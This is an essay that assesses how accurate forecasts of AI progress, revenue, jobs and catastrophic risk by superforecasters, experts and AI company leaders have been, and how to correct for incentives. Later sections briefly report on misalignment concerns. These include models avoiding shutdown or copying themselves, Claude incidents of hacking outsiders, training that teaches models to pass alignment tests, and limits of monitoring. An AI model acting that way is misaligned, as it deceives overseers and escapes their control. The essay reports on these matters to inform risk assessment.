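The longest record comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity. Most of its 172 questions concern the distant future, but 38 have been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

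| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the ratios in the four rows suggests that the evidence favours the experts by about 65 to 1. This assumes the events were independent, but all four results depended on language models improving quickly. If they count as one event, the ratio is about 2.5 to 1.

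The specialists, who came from many fields, were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, and there their optimism made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the specialists by more. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A general tendency to expect fast progress could therefore explain some of the specialists' greater accuracy on AI.

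Later forecasts underestimated progress, as those of 2022 had. In the panel's survey of November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that its score rested on five correct answers out of 15, so each problem counts for almost seven percentage points.

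By spring 2026 the forecasters had raised their forecasts, but still not by enough. METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert needs. The figure was an hour and a half when the panel answered in April and May, and the median expert and superforecaster both expected about three and a half hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of three hours and six minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed. The superforecasters had by then come to expect faster progress on this measure than the experts did, with AI managing eight-hour tasks by 2028 rather than 2030.

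People with views closer to the company leaders' did better. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast how AI would do in 2025. Most found the survey through the site's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, compared their median forecasts with the outcomes, and the forecasts were close on three of five benchmarks.

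| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

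OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% by the time many people answered, so that result makes the group look better at forecasting than it was. The group's forecast was too high only on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as the rest, which suggests that forecasting next year's scores is a poor test of beliefs about the next decade.

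Respondents' largest miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, partly because they tried to correct for incentives. According to Epoch AI, many expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores because regulators might take notice. That was plausible, but the companies published them anyway. A reader who discounted analysts' estimates of AI spending because of the analysts' motives would have made a similar mistake.

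Todd, a writer who had argued in early 2025 that AGI was quite possible by 2030, scored several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. Company leaders were the only group that mostly expected too much, and Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18. Todd also underestimated progress. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most panellists expected, but the best score had reached 94% by September.

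The ranking is plausible, but the evidence for some parts is better than for others. The experts and superforecasters gave numerical answers to fixed questions, whereas Todd assessed the leaders from speeches and interviews and fitted his rule of thumb after seeing the outcomes. Musk's forecast for 2025 did not come true on time, although Todd's rule, which allows up to three times as long, would give it until about the end of 2027. Hassabis's range still has years to run.

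### Amodei's forecast about code

The score of the best-known insider forecast depends heavily on its exact wording. On March 10, 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations to expect a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. In twelve months, Amodei added, AI "may" be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make design decisions.

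Reports soon changed Amodei's claim. Fortune (2025) wrote of 90% of "all the code produced", and a caption turned "may" into a flat statement that AI would be writing all code within a year. One expert on the panel remembered it as 90% of coding in the United States within six months and called it "a fantastic dud". Amodei had not specified a country or company, or whether the 90% meant lines of code, finished programs or working time.

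The best data on Amodei's forecast come from Anthropic. According to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026), Claude wrote less than 10% of the code that the company added to its production software in February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's October 2026 filing put the share for September at over 90%. The company's own code therefore seems to have passed 90% between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after the speech instead of three to six. If Amodei meant all the world's code, the forecast was further off, since few companies can have adopted Claude as fast as its maker.

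The measure is also uncertain. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that Anthropic does not define what counts as a contribution. Anthropic also reported that each engineer now contributes more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If humans still wrote 10% of that, each engineer would be writing more than 4.5 times their entire 2024 output by hand. Unless engineers type much faster than they used to, either Claude's share is closer to 98% or some of the "human" code is not handwritten.

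A high share of AI-written code doesn't mean that AI has replaced that much human work. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day, and an AI system adds 900 lines of tests and small tools that nobody would have written otherwise. The AI share is now 90%, although the engineer still writes as much as before.

Amodei gave no probability for the code forecast. At the same event he said he was 70 to 80% confident in a broader claim, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years. If he had been equally confident about the code deadline, the Brier score for "90% of Anthropic's code within six months" would be between 0.49 and 0.64, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Nobody can score "may be writing essentially all of it", because any outcome is consistent with "may".

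Which forecaster scores better depends on the question's deadline. A sceptic who in March 2025 expected the 90% mark to take ten years would have given perhaps a 2% chance on a question that closed after six months, and scored almost perfectly. On a question that closed after 18 months, the sceptic might have said 10% and received a Brier score of 0.81, where lower is better, while someone who had expected it within six months would have said 95% and scored 0.0025. The sceptic's timescale was wrong by a factor of nearly seven and Amodei's by a factor of at least three. A fair comparison needs each forecaster's probabilities for several deadlines, but Amodei gave only one date range.

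### Scoring only the famous claims

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that logs "the loudest public predictions about AI", marks the code forecast as a miss. By August 2026 it had settled five of its 12 forecasts, four as misses and one as a hit. The other misses were Musk's forecast for 2025, Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists. The number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The hit was the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025.

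Each verdict may be right, but the 20% hit rate is weak evidence of how well insiders forecast. Suppose a leader makes 80 modest claims, of which 70% come true, and 20 bold ones, of which 20% do. The leader is right 60% of the time, but a ledger of only the bold claims would show a hit rate of 20%.

The selection also favours one side of the argument. Only one of the 12 entries, the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away, clearly leans toward slow progress. Predictions that nothing dramatic will happen rarely make headlines, so misses like the superforecasters' 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold don't appear. Todd mentions another such miss. In July 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee AI's coming success on unsolved mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

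Leaders who grade their own forecasts have the opposite bias. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected over three years, give or take a year or two, which is a wide margin for a three-year period. But he also admitted that the specific progress in coding might have been hard to foresee.

### Revenue

Revenue is stronger evidence of usefulness than benchmark scores, because customers decide whether to pay, while companies can train their models for a particular test. Revenue forecasts were also too low, even among enthusiasts. The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion.

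Part of the mistake came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave respondents a total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would grow two to three times a year, which would have given them at most $19.2 billion even from the December figure. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times.

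The next year went the same way. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July. Anthropic's first-half revenue rose from $1.16 billion in 2025 to $16.3 billion in 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Growth then slowed, to 45% in the third quarter by Mowshowitz's calculation. Todd predicted $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026, but thinks this may be too high.

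### Jobs and economic growth

The leaders' boldest claims are about work, and most have not reached their deadlines. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest. In August 2025 Musk endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. By contrast, the panel's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% between 2025 and the end of 2030, well below the 6.8% that past trends implied.

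Todd, like most other forecasters, expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026, and so far it has had none. But AI use at work grew faster than forecast. AI assisted 5.7% of work by the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected about 4%. Both figures are small enough to be compatible with a labour market that has changed little.

The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed doubted that even very capable AI would transform the economy quickly. If AI surpassed humans in most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, they expected economic growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 and a fall in the share of adults working or seeking work from 62% to 55%. AI would account for about half of that fall, or some ten million jobs. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so such a fall could happen without unemployment reaching Amodei's 10–20%.

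Karger and colleagues also found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy comes mainly from what they think capable AI would do to it, and less from how fast they think AI will improve. A leader's record on capabilities is therefore limited evidence of how well they can forecast economic effects. Amodei may have known earlier than most economists how good the models would become at coding, but that doesn't mean he knows better how employers will respond. Company leaders see their own models and sales, but they have no similar advantage in forecasting the labour market.

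It is also unclear whether to adjust Amodei's number up or down to correct for self-interest. A forecast of mass unemployment can help sell AI products by making them look powerful, but it also gives voters a reason to restrict them.

### Why the leaders came closer on capabilities

The obvious explanation is that leaders have better information. They see models months before the public does and know how much computing power they have bought. One case on the panel supports this. In January 2025 Hassabis said DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In June 2025 the president of the institute that awards the prize said AI was "very far away" from saying anything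 serious about such problems.

The panel's median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve any of the seven by 2030. Experts who gave high probabilities most often cited Hassabis. Most who gave low ones did not mention his claim, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk. AI seems to have solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026, 20 months after Hassabis spoke. The solution came from OpenAI, not Hassabis's company, and Todd notes that formally validating it could take several years. If it holds up, anyone who said 20% will have a Brier score of 0.64 on that question. This is a single case, and it stands out partly because the claim came nearly true, but Hassabis's statement appears to have contained real information that some experts discounted.

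Inside information can't be the whole explanation, because outsiders could have done much better with public data. In the 2022 tournament, a simple rule that extended existing trends beat the individual forecasters. Todd blames two errors for forecasting progress that was too slow. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 64% after two and a half years, while a forecaster who adds two points every six months expects 12%. The doubling has to slow as scores approach 100%, but for most of the period that forecaster is far behind.

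Leaders may have taken the trend more seriously than superforecasters, who had learned from years of questions about elections and wars that things usually stay as they are. Expecting little change made superforecasters accurate on those subjects, where most dramatic events fail to happen, but it works badly when a quantity doubles several times within the forecast period.

Luck may also have helped the insiders. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will score well only when progress is rapid, and the benchmark results since 2022 all come from one such period. Hinton made his forecast about radiologists in a slower one. One panel expert recalled that Musk had long been promising self-driving cars and had always been too early. Outsiders' forecasts don't always lean in the same direction either. In 2016, 352 leading AI researchers forecast the dates of 32 milestones, and about six years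 later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their overall expectations about right. By December 2024, the median forecast among more than a thousand researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054.

These explanations call for different corrections to leaders' forecasts. If leaders know more, they should remain more accurate than other forecasters even when AI progress slows, but if they are merely optimistic, their forecasts will become the least accurate as soon as it slows. Their record doesn't yet show which explanation is right, because AI progress has not slowed since they began making dated forecasts.

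Anthropic's official forecast of "powerful AI" will be a better test, since its date is only months away. Of the four fields the company named (biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering), mathematics offers the strongest evidence for the forecast, because AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026. Todd's rule would put the date anywhere from late 2026 to early 2031 if two-year forecasts slip by the same proportion as six-month ones, which nobody has tested.

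Newer claims are harder to check. On November 3, eight days after Anthropic filed to sell shares, Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company saw a drastic acceleration of progress as "imminent", which doesn't specify a date.

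## Forecasts of AI risk, where most outcomes cannot yet be scored

AI companies publish new benchmark scores every few weeks, so a leader who expects too much or too little of AI soon looks wrong. Forecasts of catastrophe can't be checked this way. Disasters that kill a tenth of humanity within a few years have few or no precedents, so nobody can build a track record of forecasting them, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

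Proper scoring rules fail for the same reason. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a probability p that humanity will be extinct by 2100, and reports r. If humanity survives, the Brier penalty is r². If it doesn't, nobody collects a penalty. The expected penalty is therefore

(1 − p)r²,

which is lowest at r = 0 whatever the forecaster believes. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% and cares only about the score should say 0%.

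Survival is also weak evidence about who was right. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, another puts it at 0.12%, and each spreads the risk evenly over 77 years. The worried forecaster gives a 97% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the sceptic gives nearly 100%. If ten such years pass, a reader who thought the two equally likely to be right should lower the probability that the worried one is right from 50% to about 49%. If that forecaster expected the danger to begin only once AI became far more capable, those years are even weaker evidence.

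When forecasters face no penalty for error, those who gain from giving a high or low number are limited mainly by the need to sound credible, and what sounds credible depends on the audience. A 1% chance of extinction may sound alarmist at an economics conference and complacent among AI safety researchers.

### Who gains from a high or a low estimate

Most people who publish estimates of AI risk have something to gain from them, often in both directions.

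| Group | Reasons to put the risk low | Reasons to put the risk high |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Releasing products, avoiding regulation, reassuring investors | Making products look powerful, shaping the rules, recruiting worried researchers |
| Safety researchers | Keeping access to companies, winning respect from other scientists | Grants and status that depend on the problem being serious |
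| Critics and academics sceptical of AI | A reputation for seeing through hype, research money for other problems | Press coverage for calling companies reckless |
| Paid forecasters | A name for not falling for dramatic predictions | Clients who pay for warnings |

A critic can find a motive to fit any estimate of AI risk, as with stock analysts' estimates of AI spending, so a motive is a useful explanation only if it rules something out. If companies understate risk to sell products, their public risk ratings should be lower than those of informed outsiders, and should fall as more money depends on them. If companies exaggerate risk to look powerful, they should prefer warnings that don't affect sales to safeguards that reduce them. If safety researchers inflate risk to keep their grants, equally informed people with other sources of income should be less worried. If sceptics are only protecting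 a reputation for level-headedness, they should give higher estimates in long discussions whose participants are not publicly named.

Companies' behaviour fits both explanations that apply to them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies. Calvin listed acts that suggest Anthropic puts its own interests first. It had dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough. It had also told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration.

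Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, including strict filters on biological questions, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He conceded that the company could have handled some of the matters Calvin listed better.

The costly decisions are evidence against the idea that Anthropic talks about danger only to make its models look powerful, because it could have done that with talk alone. But only the company knows what each decision cost, and Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions. Amodei argues that a company has to be at the frontier to raise standards across the industry. Under that strategy, the same action usually serves both commercial success and safety, so the company's conduct seldom shows which one it cares about more.

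### Extinction estimates from the 2022 tournament

The best-known comparison of risk estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which both superforecasters and specialists badly underestimated AI's benchmark scores. The organisers could not reward anyone for a correct forecast of extinction, so, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they offered prizes for arguments that persuaded other participants and for forecasts of smaller events, such as a limited nuclear exchange. They also paid people for correctly guessing what others would answer. Paying for such guesses encourages careful thought, but it rewards people for knowing the group's opinion, which may be wrong.

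The table gives the estimates for 2100. The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, warned that nobody knows how to elicit very low probabilities reliably. He said in an interview that the true risks could be higher or lower than these numbers (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The superforecasters may have known too little about the subject, and the experts may have been biased toward seeing danger.

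The experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for most kinds of disaster, not just those involving AI. This could be because specialists exaggerate the importance of their own field, because they know more about it, or because people who fear a danger such as nuclear war choose to study it. Karger noted that people who feared one danger tended to fear the others, and a grant for AI safety research can't explain why its holder also worries about pandemics.

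Volunteers on Metaculus are further evidence that people can give high estimates without a salary at stake. In summer 2022 they put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 30%, higher than either group in the tournament did on a similar but not identical question. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the site is especially popular with people who already worry about such risks. If so, the high figure comes from who chooses to forecast there, and nobody need have shaded a forecast.

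Discussion did not close the gap between the tournament's groups. One superforecaster, Peter McCluskey, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions, and he did not notice any experts with substantial knowledge of machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had disappointed people before. When the organisers contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most had not changed their minds.

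The superforecasters' poor record on benchmarks can explain only part of the gap between their risk estimates and the experts'. When the organisers asked them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of AI-caused extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' 3%. Most of the remaining gap must come from disagreement about what happens after AGI arrives, which benchmark scores do not measure.

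The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the people who did best on the 38 resolved questions gave different estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result doesn't rule out a modest correlation. If the resolved questions measured skill about as well as one season of the Good Judgment polls did, a true correlation of 0.3 would have appeared as only about 0.18. With all 169 participants, the researchers could barely have detected that, and they would have missed anything weaker. The accuracy measure also combined AI questions with climate questions, on which the optimists about technology did worse. Still, forecasting accuracy between 2022 and 2025 doesn't show whose extinction estimate to trust.

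### Eight weeks of argument between the worried and the sceptical

In a follow-up project in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why the disagreement persisted. It recruited 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they read background material, exchanged written arguments and held video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant.

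From start to end, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants. The definition covered extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

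Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The sceptics don't seem to have been hiding their fears either, since the institute did not attach names to their statements and their estimates barely moved. Some sceptics still considered a 1% risk far too high for society to accept.

The institute asked the participants to look for "cruxes", questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought there was about a 1% chance of this, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. To be consistent, their estimates for the two possible answers must average 0.1% when weighted by probability, so a negative answer would lower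 their estimate only to about 0.09%.

That is why the evidence expected by 2030 could not close the gap. For the median pair of opponents, the best crux was expected to narrow the difference from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Anyone who expected a result to change their mind would already have moved part of the way. Progress on many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were not strong cruxes either, so by the participants' own account, the company leaders' better record on capabilities should not settle much about risk.

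Over longer periods the groups were much closer. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the worried 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause a severe harm, such as extinction or a halving of the population, within the next thousand years, and the worried gave 40%. The groups differed mainly on timing, with the worried expecting AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the sceptics by 2450.

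This pattern fits poorly with the idea that the sceptics dismissed AI risk to protect their reputations, since people who wanted to sound unworried would be unlikely to give a 30% chance of disaster. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans reached new continents, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The institute found no way to score these starting points against each other.

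Social influence may also matter. For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their estimates by 2030. The institute thinks participants would mostly treat a peer's change of mind as a sign of new information, though some might defer to their peers. The choice of participants could also have widened the gap. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped recruit the worried group, and the institute sought people who disagreed strongly. We therefore can't infer the average view of informed people from the two medians, only how far apart such people can be.

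### Risk questions that have resolved

Questions about warning signs can be scored long before any catastrophe. The AI Digest survey, whose results Epoch AI reported, asked respondents whether OpenAI would raise the official risk levels of its models during 2025. The company graded each kind of danger as low, medium, high or critical. Three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, so they were unlikely to play down the danger.

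| Risk area | Change in question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Acting autonomously | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The median forecasts for the three settled questions have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The largest error was on weapons. Many respondents correctly argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats. But the level would also rise if a model meaningfully helped someone with basic training make a known threat, and the respondents did not expect that so soon.

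As with the hacking benchmark, some respondents had wrongly expected OpenAI to be reluctant to report danger, and it raised the level in all three remaining categories. But the company defines the levels, assigns its own models to them and can drop a category, as it did with persuasion in April 2025. When a question depends on a company's rating, forecasters therefore have to predict the company's decisions as well as the danger.

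People with better credentials made a similar error about biology. According to Epoch AI, a 2025 study found that superforecasters and biology experts had drastically underestimated how much AI models could help non-experts. Superforecasters and domain experts had disagreed widely about extinction, but here both groups erred in the same direction, so a motive that only one group had can't explain the error. Both probably expected AI to improve at about the pace of earlier years, as they had with benchmarks.

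The evidence so far supports expecting dangerous abilities sooner than forecasters did, but it gives much less reason to raise estimates of how often someone will use them or how often AI will cause a disaster unprompted. Many of the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament asked about unlikely events that did not occur, which is one reason that always predicting no change beat the individual forecasters. The AI Digest respondents also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, when the figure was about 0.6%.

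### What Anthropic's staff expect

A staff survey might reveal whether people inside AI companies privately think their products are less powerful or less disruptive than the companies say. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put mostly the same questions to Anthropic's employees and to American adults. The questions covered work and science but not extinction, so the survey tests only part of what companies say about the effects of AI.

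The two groups largely agreed on what AI can already do but disagreed about what comes next. 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, and 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work. The staff therefore share their leaders' expectations, which makes it less likely that the leaders' public forecasts are pure salesmanship.

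Anthropic's employees did not deny that automation causes unemployment, as staff might at a company that wanted to hide its product's harms. In both their group and the comparison group, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

The survey can't show why the staff expect so much more. Sacher and colleagues point to experience, because Anthropic's employees build and use the newest models every day. Among the staff, 59% said AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. But the gap in expectations could also come from motivated belief, or from selection, since people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join such a company.

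Design differences also affect the size of the gap. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that the company polled 1,334 employees internally, while a polling firm surveyed 10,980 members of an opt-in online panel. The public could answer "don't know", whereas staff could only skip a question. Depending on the question, 12–21% of the public answered "don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers. When the firm repeated the survey in September, the share of the public expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%.

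Sacher and colleagues also ran each person's answers through an economic model built by Anthropic. The median employee's answers implied 17.1% growth in 2030, and the median American's implied 5.4%. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, which asked for growth directly, AI company employees had expected 2.5% a year. Part of the difference between 17.1% and 2.5% must come from the model, because even the public's answers implied more than twice 2.5%. Anthropic says its employees' answers are not the company's forecast.

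### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders can check a company's judgment about its current models before any disaster, by examining the evidence behind it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) as low. Its reasons were that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely to run through all of a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder kinds. The company had previously rated this risk very low, and it raised the rating about two months before filing to sell shares. A company that set its ratings to please investors would have had reason to leave the rating unchanged.

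Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

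A simple calculation shows why the reason matters. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model capable of causing one, aims that would lead it to try, and safeguards that fail. If the chance of a capable model is 2%, the chance of such aims in a capable model is 30% and the chance that the safeguards then fail is 50%, the overall risk is

0.02 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.3%.

Another reviewer might reach the same 0.3% by trusting the alignment training instead, giving a 50% chance that the model is capable enough but only a 0.6% chance that it has dangerous aims. If the next model raises the chance of sufficient capability to 80%, the first reviewer's estimate rises to 12% and the second's to about 0.5%. METR's agreement with Anthropic, like the first reviewer's estimate, depends on limited capability, and it may not last beyond a few more generations of models.

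Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it did neither, and its feedback led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions. The review was fairly lightweight because the reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report.

Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to judge it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that it would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants. Anthropic did not pay METR for its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026), but it could edit the text before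 METR approved it. METR also needs access to Anthropic's models and data, which a harsh verdict could endanger.

METR's reviews are some evidence that the ties did not make it lenient. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for the risk from AI that automates AI research. The opposite bias is also possible, since people who choose to work on dangerous AI probably worry about it more than most. But METR agreed that the risk was low, which a reviewer determined to find danger would not have done. METR's job is to look closely at AI, so its staff do have a reason to like the conclusion that the danger is small so far but outsiders need to look more closely, though that would not make the conclusion wrong.

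With more access, METR became more worried about one question. In November, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had by then crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Whether models have crossed such a threshold is one of the few questions about AI risk that could be settled in months instead of decades, and the company and an outsider with access to its private data may disagree about whether the models have already crossed this one.

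Readers can't settle the matter for themselves. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the evidence could help other AI developers, which is a legitimate reason for a company with rivals but also a convenient one.

Full disclosure might not be enough either. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests are hard to interpret, because training may have taught the models only to do well on the tests. METR had the same difficulty with Anthropic's private data. Much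 of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure what it meant.

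## Correcting for incentives: weighting, anonymity, disclosure and track records

Readers who can't inspect an insider's evidence can still use the forecast if they know roughly how far off such forecasts usually are. Ignoring everyone with a stake would avoid their bias but also lose much of the available knowledge.

### Bias and scatter

A forecaster's errors have two parts. Bias is the average error, and variance measures how widely the forecasts scatter around their own average. The two add up:

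expected squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose an insider who works for the manufacturer and an independent outsider both forecast how many years a new type of battery will take to reach the market. The insider's forecasts are two years too early on average, with a variance of 1 (a standard deviation of one year). The outsider's forecasts are right on average but have a variance of 9 (a standard deviation of three years). Expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, which is 2² + 1 = 5 for the insider and 0² + 9 = 9 for the outsider, so the insider is more accurate on this measure despite the bias.

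A reader who knows the bias can add two years to the insider's forecast, which cuts its error to 1. Combining the corrected forecast with the outsider's then helps a little more. If their errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to their variances, which gives the insider 90% and the outsider 10%.

| What the reader uses | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Outsider alone | 9 |
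| Insider alone, uncorrected | 5 |
| 64% insider, 36% outsider, uncorrected | 3.2 |
| Insider alone, corrected | 1 |
| 90% insider, 10% outsider, corrected | 0.9 |

The third row suits a reader who knows that the insider is usually off by two years but not in which direction.

### When the bias is unknown or changes

Correcting for a bias that isn't there makes a forecast worse. If the insider is right on average, adding two years raises the expected error from 1 to 5. If the insider's forecast is already two years too late, adding two more makes it four years late and the expected error 17, almost twice the outsider's. A reader who had discounted stock analysts' estimates of AI spending as hype would have made this mistake.

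Past forecasts are a safer basis for a correction than guesses about motive. If the insider's bias is constant, a reader who estimates it from one past forecast has an expected error of 2, or 1.25 with four past forecasts whose errors are independent, compared with 9 for the outsider.

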